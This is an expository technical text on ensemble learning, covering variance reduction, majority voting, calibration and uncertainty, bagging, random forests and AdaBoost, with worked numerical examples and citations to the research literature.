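# Ensembles for reliable prediction: bagging, boosting, deep ensembles and test-time augmentation

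## How averaging and voting reduce error

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of predictors that run on the same input and a rule that merges their outputs into one, usually an average or a vote. The predictors, called members, may be decision trees, neural networks or several runs of one language model. People build ensembles because the merged prediction is often more accurate than a typical member's, and because disagreement among the members gives some indication of how far to trust it. Both benefits depend on the members making different mistakes. Since about 1990, much of the research has been on ways to make their mistakes differ without making the members much less accurate.

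### Bias, variance and correlated errors

A predictor is a function that takes an input, such as the description of a house, and returns an output, such as a price. A learning procedure builds it from a training set, a collection of examples with known answers, such as past sales. A different batch of sales from the same town would have produced a somewhat different predictor, so if we repeated the training on many such batches, the predicted prices for any one house would scatter. Bias is the gap between the centre of that scatter and the best possible prediction, and variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their centre. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) uses the familiar picture of a dartboard, where bias is how far the cluster of darts sits from the bullseye and variance is how widely the darts spread. For squared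 error, the expected error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise in the prices themselves, which no predictor can remove. The random starting weights of a neural network also cause scatter, even when the training data stay the same.

Averaging does nothing about bias when all the members come from one procedure. As Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009), in their textbook chapter *Random Forests*, point out, the average then has the same expected value as any single member, so the only possible gain is in variance. How large that gain is depends on correlation. Take M members, each with variance s², and let r be the correlation between the predictions of any two. The variance of their sum contains M terms of size s² and M(M − 1) terms of size r·s². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average:

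r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/M

With s² = 1 and ten uncorrelated members, averaging reduces the variance from 1 to 0.1. With r = 0.5, it reduces the variance only to 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 0.55. Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below 0.5, and even a thousand members would bring it only to 0.5005. Negative correlation would reduce the variance further, but r cannot be lower than −1/(M − 1) because a variance cannot be negative, and in a large ensemble that limit is close to zero.

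The r in this formula is the correlation between members' predictions at a single input, over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, including the draw of the training set. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman warn against confusing it with the similarity between the finished members of one ensemble, compared across many inputs. If the sales records happen to contain a few overpriced houses on one street, every member trained on those records will tend to overprice that street, however independent the random choices inside each member's training.

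Training each member on separate data does not guarantee uncorrelated errors, though. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (O'Connell, 2026) proves that the floor is above zero under very mild conditions for forests, which are ensembles of randomised decision trees. Part of the floor arises because the same training examples carry weight in many trees. The rest arises because trees grown independently arrive at similar rules, even when no two trees share an example. Reducing correlation can also make members less accurate. *Understanding Random Forests* (Louppe, 2014) describes a setting in which two randomised models trained on the same data reach zero correlation when their predictions are perfectly random, which would make them useless. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman derived a bound on the error of forests that reflects this trade-off between accurate members and uncorrelated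 ones.

### The arithmetic of a vote

Class labels can't be averaged, so ensembles usually combine them by majority vote. Suppose three members are each right 70% of the time, independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.064 + 0.288, or 35.2%, which is worse than one member alone. With eleven members, the majority is right 92.2% of the time in the first case and 24.7% in the second. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result for juries in 1785. With two options and independent voters, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows if each voter is right more than half the time, and approaches 0 if each is right less than half the time.

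Independence is doing most of the work here. Keep three members at 70% and change only where their mistakes fall:

- If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote is right 70% of the time and the extra members are a waste.
- If no two ever fail on the same input, the vote is always right.
- If every failure coincides with a failure of exactly one other member, two of the three are wrong on 45% of inputs, and the vote is right only 55% of the time.

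Uneven difficulty can also make voting less accurate than a single member, and it is probably the more common cause. Suppose every member answers the easy half of the questions correctly and has a 40% chance of being right on each of the others, with independent errors on any given question. Each member's overall accuracy is again 70%. A vote of three scores 100% on the easy half but only 35.2% on the hard half, for an overall accuracy of 67.6%. Condorcet's condition therefore has to hold for each question, which matters for repeated sampling from one language model.

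### What disagreement is worth

For numerical predictions there is an exact statement that needs no assumption about independence. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that on every single input

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

If the target is 10 and the two members predict 8 and 13, their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The ensemble predicts 10.5, and each member is 2.5 away from that, so the spread is 6.25. The identity gives the ensemble's squared error as 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25, which is the square of its 0.5 error. If the first member predicts 12 instead of 8, the members' squared errors are still 4 and 9, but both predictions are now on the same side of the target. The ensemble predicts 12.5, the spread is only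 0.25, and the ensemble's squared error is 6.25. The identity follows from writing each member's error as its difference from the average prediction plus the average's difference from the target, then squaring and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel because the members' differences from their average sum to zero.

Since the spread cannot be negative, the ensemble's error is never higher than the average error of its members, but it can easily be higher than the error of the best member. For example, if the target is 10 and two members predict 10 and 14, the ensemble predicts 12, even though the first member was exactly right. The identity also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to one. Krogh and Vedelsby note that the best weight for a poor or redundant member may be zero.

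Measuring the spread, which they call ambiguity, requires no correct answers, so they used it to choose training data. Five small networks learned a square wave from examples that arrived one at a time. In half of the 80 runs, each new example was random. In the other half, it was the input on which the networks disagreed most, out of 800 random candidates. Choosing by disagreement gave clearly lower error and less scatter between runs. Large disagreement on an input guarantees that the ensemble's members have a large average error, but the networks can also agree and all be wrong.

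Krogh and Vedelsby say that ensemble members should disagree as much as possible, provided they also generalise well, but their own experiments did not clearly support this. When they withheld a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each of five networks, the networks differed more but each performed worse. Over 12 runs, the ensemble's error was the same as with no examples withheld. In other set-ups, withholding examples sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

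Wood and colleagues explain why there is no general rule here. They take the expected loss of an ensemble over possible training sets and prove that

expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected spread of the members around their combined prediction. For squared error this is the older identity joined to the split into bias and variance. The new part is that the same form holds for a wide family of other losses, among them cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. The catch is that the merging rule has to match the loss. Squared error calls for the ordinary mean. Cross-entropy calls for a normalised geometric mean: multiply the members' probabilities for each class, take the M-th root, and rescale so that the results sum to one. If two members give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) for two classes, the ordinary mean gives the first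 class 0.7 and the geometric mean gives it 0.75. The theorem makes no claim that either predicts better.

Diversity lowers an ensemble's loss only while its members' average bias and variance stay the same, as they roughly do when an ensemble grows. In an experiment with regression trees on Californian house prices, Wood and colleagues found that both stayed constant as they added trees, so the whole improvement came from diversity. Changing the members can change their bias and variance too. On images of handwritten digits, ensembles of networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than ensembles of networks with 100, but performed worse because the larger networks were individually much better.

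Majority votes do not fit this scheme. If two of three members choose one label and the third chooses another, the vote beats the average member when the two are right and does worse when the third is right, although the amount of disagreement is the same. Wood and colleagues prove that when the loss counts only right and wrong, no measure of diversity that ignores the true label can account for the ensemble's gain, however the members' predictions are combined, and that the effect of diversity can be negative.

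### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Most classifiers return a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence in its answer. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines it so that 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

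If a two-class model makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.9 and 50 at confidence 0.7, and 40 in each group are correct, it is overconfident by 0.1 in the first group and underconfident by 0.1 in the second. Expected calibration error, the most common summary of such gaps, sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The result here is 0.1 if each group has its own bin, but zero if one wide bin holds all 100 predictions, because average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.8. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) lists this sensitivity to the bins as a known weakness. A deeper weakness is that predictions can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, as when a weather forecaster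 announces the yearly average chance of rain every day.

Two other scores avoid both problems, since they need no bins and reward forecasts that are informative as well as calibrated. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, summed over classes and averaged over inputs. Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true class. A prediction of (0.9, 0.1) has a Brier score of 0.02 if the first class is true and 1.62 if the second is. Its negative log-likelihood is 0.105 or 2.303. The Brier score can never exceed 2, but negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the probability of the true class approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Both scores are lowest in expectation when the model states the true probabilities. In the group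 above with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 80%, the average negative log-likelihood is 0.545, and stating 0.8 would have lowered it to 0.500.

Averaging the members' predicted probabilities never gives a higher negative log-likelihood than the members have on average, because the logarithm is concave. For example, two members that give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an average negative log-likelihood of 1.204, while their mean prediction of 0.5 has one of 0.693. Averaging also never raises confidence above the members' average confidence. This helps if the members are overconfident, but if they are already calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble ends up underconfident.

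The usual complaint about neural networks has been that they are overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier had an expected calibration error of 16.53% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 4.85% for a much older five-layer design. They argue that after a large network has fitted nearly all its training examples, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, negative log-likelihood on test images got worse while the error rate improved from 29% to 27%.

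Temperature scaling worked best of the remedies tested. A classifier's last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before the softmax. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 moves them further apart. With T = 2, a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.75, 0.25). The practitioner picks the T that minimises negative log-likelihood on labelled examples kept out of training. Scaling keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. On a 110-layer network, it cut calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%, while a more flexible correction with about ten thousand parameters overfitted and raised the error to 25.49%.

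Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling back to a statistical test that David Cox published in 1958. They also prove that it is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Because it has only one parameter, T, it moves all confidences in the same direction, so it cannot fix the example above, where one group's confidences need to fall and the other's need to rise. And if the model classifies every held-out example correctly, fitting drives T towards zero and makes the model completely certain, which is a bad outcome if it made no errors only because the held-out set was small.

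A more serious limit is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as images from a new hospital's scanner or a camera with fog on its lens. Guo and colleagues assume that training, held-out and test data all come from one source. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, summarise an earlier comparison which found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when this assumption fails. Gillis and Trappenberg note that corrections fitted after training lose their effect under shift. Disagreement among ensemble members might adjust to fog because it varies from one input to the next, but a temperature chosen on clear images cannot.

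### Two sources of doubt

A 50/50 prediction can reflect aleatoric uncertainty, where the outcome is random and no amount of data would settle it, or epistemic uncertainty, where the right model is in doubt and more data would help. A single probability does not show which kind is present. One way to try to separate them is to use an ensemble and compute entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p·log₂ p over the classes. It is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for (0.5, 0.5).

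In the version for a finite ensemble that Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out, total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. It splits exactly into the average entropy of the members and a remainder that measures their disagreement:

total entropy = average member entropy + disagreement

The members' average entropy is usually read as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Two members that predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a total entropy of 1 bit. Each member has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the remaining 0.531 bits are disagreement. If both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the total is also 1 bit, but all of it is member entropy. Someone deciding which inputs to pay an expert to label should prefer the first case. Gillis and Trappenberg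 point out that choosing by total entropy spends the budget on inputs that are merely noisy. For numerical outputs, the same survey gives a parallel split, in which the average of the members' predicted variances is the aleatoric part and the variance of their mean predictions, which is Krogh and Vedelsby's spread, is the epistemic part.

The arithmetic is correct, but Wimmer and colleagues object to the labels. Average member entropy reflects what the members currently predict, so if those predictions are wrong, the estimate of noise may be wrong too. The disagreement term also behaves oddly as a measure of ignorance. A very large ensemble whose members spread evenly over every probability from 0 to 1 is about as close to knowing nothing as an ensemble can get, yet its disagreement is only 0.28 bits. An ensemble split evenly between members certain of one class and members certain of the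 other scores a full bit, though it has ruled out every probability in between. Ensembles of neural networks also rarely have more than five or ten members, too few to represent the range of plausible models well.

In practice, the worst case comes from correlation between the networks. If ten networks all give the same wrong class a probability of 0.99, their total entropy is 0.08 bits and their disagreement is zero.

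## Bagging and random forests, from 1994

Neural networks were an early test case for ensembles. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) chose a network's design and settings by cross-validation, which means training repeatedly on part of the data and testing on the rest. They then showed that combining several similar networks could reduce the remaining error. A few years later, Leo Breiman found a way to get different models from almost any learning procedure by changing only the training data.

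### Breiman's algorithm

If we had many independent training sets, we could train one predictor on each and average them, which would remove nearly all of the variance. Usually we have only one. Breiman imitated new training sets with the bootstrap, a statistical technique that draws fresh samples from the data already in hand. He called the method bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating". It has four steps:

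1. From a training set of N examples, draw N examples at random with replacement. Some examples turn up several times and others not at all.
2. Train a predictor on this resample in the usual way.
3. Repeat both steps many times, with a new resample each time.
4. For a new input, run all the predictors. Average their outputs if they are numbers, or take the most common answer if they are classes.

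Breiman (1996) tested bagging mainly on decision trees in *Bagging Predictors*, which he submitted in September 1994. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above some threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the prediction. On seven data sets, Breiman compared a single tree with a vote of 50 bagged trees. For real data, he held out a random 10% of the examples for testing and averaged the results over 100 such splits. For simulated data, he generated new examples 100 times.

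Bagging reduced the error rate on all seven datasets. On the waveform data, a simulated three-class problem, the error rate fell from 29.1% to 19.3%. The lowest possible rate is 14%, so bagging removed about two-thirds of the avoidable error. On medical records of diabetes, the rate fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%. Breiman suspected that this was close to the limit, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had reached only 22.3%. Another result, a fall from 4.9% to 2.8% in predicting which heart attack patients would die, is hard to trust. To balance the classes, the data included nine copies of the record of each patient who died, so copies of the same record probably ended up in both the training set and the test set.

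For numerical predictions, 25 bagged trees cut the mean squared error by between 21% and 46% on five data sets. Small ensembles were enough. On the waveform data, the error rate was 21.8% with 10 resamples, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with both 50 and 100. We would expect this levelling off from the variance formula.

Breiman also tried averaging the trees' class probabilities instead of counting votes. The error rates were virtually identical, but the averaged probabilities were more accurate than a single tree's. The waveform data come from known equations, so he could calculate the true probability of each class. The average gap between estimated and true probability was 0.189 for one tree and 0.124 for 25 bagged trees.

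### When resampling helps and when it hurts

Breiman attributed the gains to instability. A learner is unstable if a small change in the training data can change its output a lot. Decision trees are unstable because changing a few training examples can change the first split, and with it every split below. For squared error, averaging predictions over independent training sets reduces the expected error by exactly their variance, so a learner whose predictions barely change with a new training set gains little.

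Bagging also loses some accuracy because it resamples one data set instead of drawing new ones from the population. The reduction in variance usually outweighs this loss when the learner is unstable, but a stable learner gains little to offset it.

Both effects appeared in one of Breiman's simulations. He fitted linear regressions to 60 examples with 30 input variables, adding the variables one at a time in order of usefulness. When a regression used only some of the variables, small changes in the data could change which ones the procedure picked, and bagging tended to help. When it used nearly all of them, the procedure had few choices to make, and bagging increased the error. In the variant where only three variables mattered, choosing a few variables was already close to optimal, and the best bagged predictor was no better than the best ordinary one.

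Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, are so stable that bagging left their printed error rates unchanged on six data sets. In a two-class problem, bagging can change the prediction only if the nearest neighbour is missing from at least half of the resamples. Each resample contains that neighbour with probability 0.632, so with 100 resamples the chance that it is missing from at least half is below 1%.

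In 1996, stability was mostly a qualitative idea. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, give it an exact form. They call an algorithm (ε, δ)-stable if, for any training set and any input, no more than a fraction δ of the training examples would move the prediction by more than ε if someone removed that one example and retrained. They prove that bagging makes any algorithm stable in this sense, provided its predictions stay between 0 and 1. With n training examples, and with p as the probability that a resample contains a given example, the guarantee holds whenever

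δ·ε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p))

With 1,000 training examples, resamples that each take half of them without repeats, and δ = 0.1, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.05. So at any input, at most 100 of the 1,000 examples could move the prediction by more than 0.05. The theorem holds for any data and base algorithm, even at inputs unlike any in the training set. Soloff and colleagues also construct an algorithm for which bagging does no better than this bound, apart from a constant factor. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the guarantee to the removal of several examples at once.

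However, the guarantee applies to an average over all possible resamples, and a real ensemble needs on the order of n members to match it, which Soloff and colleagues consider unrealistic in most cases. The guarantee also allows a few examples to have a large influence. For example, an algorithm might memorise its training inputs and predict 1 for those and 0 for everything else. If each resample contains half the examples, the bagged prediction for a training input is 0.5, and removing that one example drops it to 0. Stability also doesn't imply accuracy, since a procedure that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly stable.

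### When a vote makes things worse

Unlike an average of numerical predictions, a vote among classifiers can do worse than its members do on average. To determine when voting helps, Breiman called a learning procedure order-correct at an input if, over many training sets, it predicts the most likely class for that input more often than any other class.

In his example, an input belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9 and to class 2 with probability 0.1. The procedure is unstable and predicts class 1 for only 60% of training sets, so a single predictor is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. In a vote over many predictors, class 1 wins practically every time because it is the most frequent prediction. The vote is therefore right with probability 0.90, the highest possible for this input.

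If the procedure instead predicts class 1 for only 40% of training sets, a single predictor is right with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The vote picks class 2 and is right with probability 0.10. Disagreement among the members was useful here because some of them predicted the more likely class by chance, and the vote overrides them. The overall effect of voting depends on how many inputs are of each kind, so voting can make a bad classifier worse.

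With two classes, order-correctness is Condorcet's condition that each voter should be right more than half the time. With more classes, it is easier to satisfy. If members choose the right class 40% of the time and each of two wrong classes 30% of the time, the plurality vote of many independent members is nearly always right, even though each member is wrong 60% of the time.

There is also a guarantee for votes. In *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, Larsen (2022) studies how many training examples a classifier needs. A learning algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any distribution of inputs and given enough examples, it returns a classifier with an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Larsen considers the "realizable" case, in which some rule in a known class produces every label without noise. The VC dimension d measures the flexibility of that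 class, and is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way.

Picking any rule in the class that fits all the training examples requires, in the worst case, a number of examples proportional to (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. The best known lower limit for any algorithm is smaller, proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, and for more than thirty years nobody knew whether an algorithm could reach it. In 2016, Steve Hanneke found one that does, by taking a vote among rules trained on carefully chosen overlapping subsets of the data. Larsen proved that ordinary bagging also reaches the limit, with far fewer members. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, his theorem requires 233 resamples, while Hanneke's construction uses about 1,480 subsets.

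Part of the intuition is that any two resamples leave out different examples. Each rule fits the examples the other missed, so the two are unlikely to be wrong on the same inputs. This argument fails with many resamples, because together they cover almost the whole training set, so the full proof needs a different argument. "Optimal" means optimal up to a constant factor that Larsen does not specify. The theorem also assumes perfect labels, so we can't use it to predict how much bagging should help on data like the diabetes records.

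### From random subspaces to random forests

Bagged trees still resemble one another. If one input feature is much more informative than the rest, most of the trees will split on it first, whichever examples they trained on. One remedy is to give each tree only some of the features. In 1995, Ho, in *Random Decision Forests*, trained trees to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images. Every tree used all of the images but only 100 or 200 randomly chosen features, out of 400 or 852. Because a tree's output does not depend on features it never used, each tree generalised differently. Accuracy on new images rose almost every time Ho added a tree, and in the longest run it was still rising at 40 trees.

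Ho (1998), in *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, compared this approach with bootstrap resampling. In classifying DNA sequences with 180 features, two trees trained on random halves of the features agreed on 75% of test cases, compared with 91% for two trees trained on bootstrap resamples. The resampled trees were sometimes more accurate individually, but the random-subspace forests were more accurate on the four main data sets, though only barely on one with only nine features. In a wider comparison of fourteen data sets, the method did best with many features and many examples, and lost its advantage when both were scarce.

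Hiding features can also help where resampling examples does not. In *Nearest Neighbors in Random Subspaces*, Ho applied the method to nearest-neighbour classifiers for digits and found that the combination could beat the ordinary classifier, given a suitable number of features. So a learner that is stable when examples are resampled may still be unstable when features are hidden.

Breiman combined the two sources of randomness in his 2001 paper *Random Forests*. He grew each tree on a bootstrap resample, and at every split the algorithm could choose only among a few input variables. These were randomly selected again for each split, so a tree could eventually use all of the variables. He grew the trees to full size without pruning. The number of variables per split was either one or roughly the base-2 logarithm of the total, which is 6 for a data set with 60 variables. Breiman was surprised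 that a single random variable per split often worked well.

Resampling also makes it possible to estimate the forest's error without a separate test set. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 0.366 for N = 100 and approaches 1/e, or about 0.368, as N grows. For each example, therefore, a little over a third of the trees never trained on it. Breiman calculated the out-of-bag error by taking a vote among only those trees for each example and counting the mistakes. In his earlier experiments, this estimate was about as accurate as using a separate test set of the same size as the training set. It is somewhat too high when the forest is small, because each vote includes only about a third of the trees.

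### Strength and correlation

Breiman proved that a forest's error rate converges to a limit as the number of trees grows, so adding trees does not cause overfitting, though the limit may still be high. His bound on this limit uses the margin of a vote, which is the share of votes for the right class minus the largest share for any wrong class. A forest makes a mistake when its margin is negative. The strength s is the average margin over all inputs. With two classes, a strength of 0.6 means that the trees are right 80% of the time on average.

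The derivation needs s to be positive and has three steps:

- A negative margin is more than s below the average margin. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can stray far from its mean, then implies that the error rate is at most the variance of the margin divided by s².
- Score a tree +1 on an input if it votes for the right class, −1 if it votes for the forest's most popular wrong class, and 0 otherwise. The margin is the average of these scores over the trees. In a large forest, its variance is at most r times the average variance of one tree's scores, where r is the average correlation between the scores of two trees.
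- A score squared is never more than 1, and the scores average s, so the average variance of one tree's scores is at most 1 − s².

Together these give

error rate ≤ r(1 − s²)/s²

With s = 0.6 and r = 0.2, the bound is 0.2 × 0.64/0.36, or about 0.36. With r = 0.1 it is about 0.18. Halving the correlation halves the bound, as long as the strength stays the same. (This is not the r of the variance formula, since it compares finished trees across many inputs.)

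The bound predicts actual error rates poorly. In the two-class case with r = 0.2, it permits an error rate of 36%, although the average tree is wrong only 20% of the time. Breiman expected it to be loose and meant it as a guide to what matters. In one of his simulations, he generated a problem with ten classes and 1,000 input variables, each only slightly informative, on which the lowest possible error rate was 1.0%. With 25 random variables per split, the strength was 0.28 and the correlation 0.065, so the bound comes to about 76%. The forest's actual error rate was 2.8%, even though its average tree was wrong 60% of the time. The forest was probably order-correct on most inputs, because the wrong votes were split among nine classes and the correct class still got the most votes.

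The bound is more useful for thinking about how much randomness to add. On sonar data with 60 variables, Breiman varied the number available at each split from 1 to 50. Strength stopped rising after about four, but correlation kept going up. The error rate was lowest at around four to eight variables and then gradually rose. On a larger set of satellite images, strength and correlation both rose slowly as he allowed more variables at each split, and the error fell slightly. Breiman guessed that strength levels off at a higher number of variables when data sets are larger and more complex.

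### How much forests gained over bagging

Breiman's 1996 and 2001 papers share several data sets, so we can compare the single pruned tree and bagged trees from the first with the random forests from the second. The later paper also tested AdaBoost, which trains trees in sequence and puts more weight on the examples that earlier trees got wrong. All figures are test error rates in per cent.

| Data set | Pruned tree (1996) | Bagged trees (1996) | Random forest (2001) | AdaBoost (2001) |
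|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 23.9 | 24.2 | 26.6 |

For letters and satellite images, the training and test sets had the same sizes in both papers. For glass and diabetes, the random splits differed, so the small gap between 23.9% and 24.2% means little. On letters, random selection of variables cut the error of bagged trees by almost half. On diabetes it made no visible difference, which fits Breiman's suspicion that the error on that data set could not be reduced much further.

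The single-tree column in the 2001 paper exaggerates how much forests improve on a single tree. It reports the average error of the unpruned, randomised trees inside the forest, which is 19.8% on the letters data. Someone using only one tree would choose a pruned one, which has an error of 12.6%.

Random forests had a lower error rate than AdaBoost on 12 of the 19 data sets in that comparison, usually by a small amount. They were also much faster to train because each split considered few variables. On images of handwritten zip codes, training 100 trees with one variable per split took four minutes on a Macintosh of the time, while AdaBoost took almost three hours. Breiman also found that forests were much less sensitive than AdaBoost to wrong labels in the training data.

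### Is it all variance reduction?

The textbook explanation for these gains is that a forest has the same bias as its trees but lower variance. But at the end of the 2001 paper, Breiman conjectured that forests also reduce bias, by a mechanism he could not identify. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) take up the question in *Why do Random Forests Work?* by treating trees as smoothers, predictors that output a weighted average of the training labels. A forest can spread the weight over several training examples, whereas a fully grown regression tree puts it all on one.

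A tree trained on two examples, (0, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 10, can split on either input and fit both examples perfectly. At the new point (1, 0), a tree that splits on the first input predicts 10, and a tree that splits on the second predicts 0. A forest of these two trees predicts the average, 5. At the training points the two trees agree, so the forest gives the same predictions as either tree. A forest therefore follows the data closely near training examples and averages differing predictions where the data don't determine the answer. Wyner and colleagues called this behaviour "spiked-smooth" and linked it to trees that fit their training data perfectly. Curth and colleagues later measured it and found that forests of smaller trees show it too, though less strongly.

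They argue that this smoothing reduces the effect of noise in the training labels, makes the result depend less on which of many equally plausible trees the algorithm happens to grow, and allows predictions that no single tree can make, such as the 5 in the example.

They simulated data with five inputs and varied the noise to see whether label noise was the main factor. Mentch and Zhou had argued in 2020 that forests do especially well when labels are noisy. The simulations supported this for new labels at the original training inputs: bagged forests beat single trees when there was noise and lost to them when there was none. At new inputs, however, forests were more accurate than single trees at every noise level, including zero. Adding trees never increased the error. Restricting each split to fewer variables reduced the error at first, then increased it once the trees became too random.

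The zero-noise result rules out label noise as the full explanation, but it doesn't contradict the textbook definition of variance. That definition also covers chance differences in which inputs ended up in the training set and which of several equally good splits the algorithm picked, and both remain when the labels are perfect. Curth and colleagues object to measuring a tree's bias by its average prediction over repeated training, because there may be no single tree that can produce that average. They prefer to compare the best predictor that each method can reach, and by that standard a forest's bias is never higher than a tree's and can be lower. However, their two terms don't generally add up to the expected error in estimating the true average outcome, and twice their sum is only an upper limit on that error.

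## Boosting and the margin explanation, from 1990

Bagging and random forests combine trees that are fairly accurate on their own, whereas boosting began with a theoretical question about rules that barely beat guessing. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant distinguished two kinds of learning algorithm for two-class problems. Given enough examples, a strong learner can bring its error rate as close to zero as desired. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than a coin toss, with an error rate of at most ½ − γ for some small γ, but it must do so for every distribution of inputs. Kearns and Valiant asked whether a weak learner can always be turned into a strong one.

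The obvious approach is to run the weak learner many times and take a majority vote, but Kearns argued in 1988 that this fails. Nothing stops the learner from returning the same rule each time, and a vote among copies is no better than one copy. Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that the answer is still yes, using a construction that changes the examples between runs:

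1. Train a first rule on the original examples.
2. Train a second rule on a filtered stream of examples in which the first rule is right exactly half the time.
3. Train a third rule only on examples where the first two disagree.
4. For a new input, take the majority vote of the three.

If each rule has an error rate of at most a on the distribution it trained on, the vote has an error rate of at most 3a² − 2a³ on the original one. This is the error rate of a vote of three independent rules that are each wrong with probability a, but Schapire's filtering guarantees the bound without assuming independence. With a = 0.4, the bound is 35.2%. Each of the three rules can itself be a vote of three, and so on. Four more levels lower the bound to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1% and then 2.8%, with up to 3⁵ = 243 weak rules in the final classifier.

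The construction requires a weak learner that works on every distribution, because each filter creates a new distribution. Kearns and Valiant had shown that algorithms can learn some functions weakly but not strongly when inputs always come from the uniform distribution.

Freund (1990), in *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority*, replaced the nested votes with one large vote and showed that this used the smallest possible number of rules. However, his algorithm required γ as an input, and in practice nobody knows γ in advance.

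### AdaBoost

Freund and Schapire removed that requirement in 1995 with AdaBoost, short for "adaptive boosting". The full account is Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*. For two classes, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n.
2. Train a member on the weighted examples. Let ε be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong.
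3. Give this member α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) votes.
4. Multiply the weight of every example it got wrong by e^α and of every other example by e^−α. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
5. Return to step 2, for T rounds in all. For a new input, each member casts its α votes, and the class with more votes wins.

A member with ε = 0.5 gets no votes, and one with ε = 0.1 gets 1.10.

Five points lie on a line at positions 1 to 5, with classes +, +, −, −, +. The ensemble members are decision stumps, trees with a single split. No stump can fit all five points, since the class changes twice along the line. The best one predicts + below 2.5 and − above, and misses only the point at 5. So ε = 0.2, α = 0.69 and e^α = 2. The missed point's weight doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the other four halve to 0.1, and dividing by the total of 0.8 gives 0.5 and 0.125.

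| Position | Class | Weight, round 1 | Weight, round 2 | Weight, round 3 | Votes for + minus votes for − |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | + | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 3 | − | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | −0.44 |
| 4 | − | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.083 | −0.44 |
| 5 | + | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.66 |

Under the new weights, the first stump's error is exactly one half. Freund and Schapire point out that this always happens, so the next member gains nothing by repeating the last one. In round 2, a stump that predicts + only above 4.5 ties for the lowest error, 0.25, and gets 0.55 votes. In round 3, the best stump predicts + everywhere, with an error of 0.167, and gets 0.80 votes. Together, the three stumps classify all five points correctly.

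The share of training examples that the vote gets wrong is at most the product, over all rounds, of 2√(ε(1 − ε)), where ε is the weighted error of the member added in that round. If every member has a weighted error of 40%, each round multiplies this bound by about 0.98. With 1,000 training examples, the bound falls below 1/1,000 after 339 rounds, so the vote must then be right on all of them.

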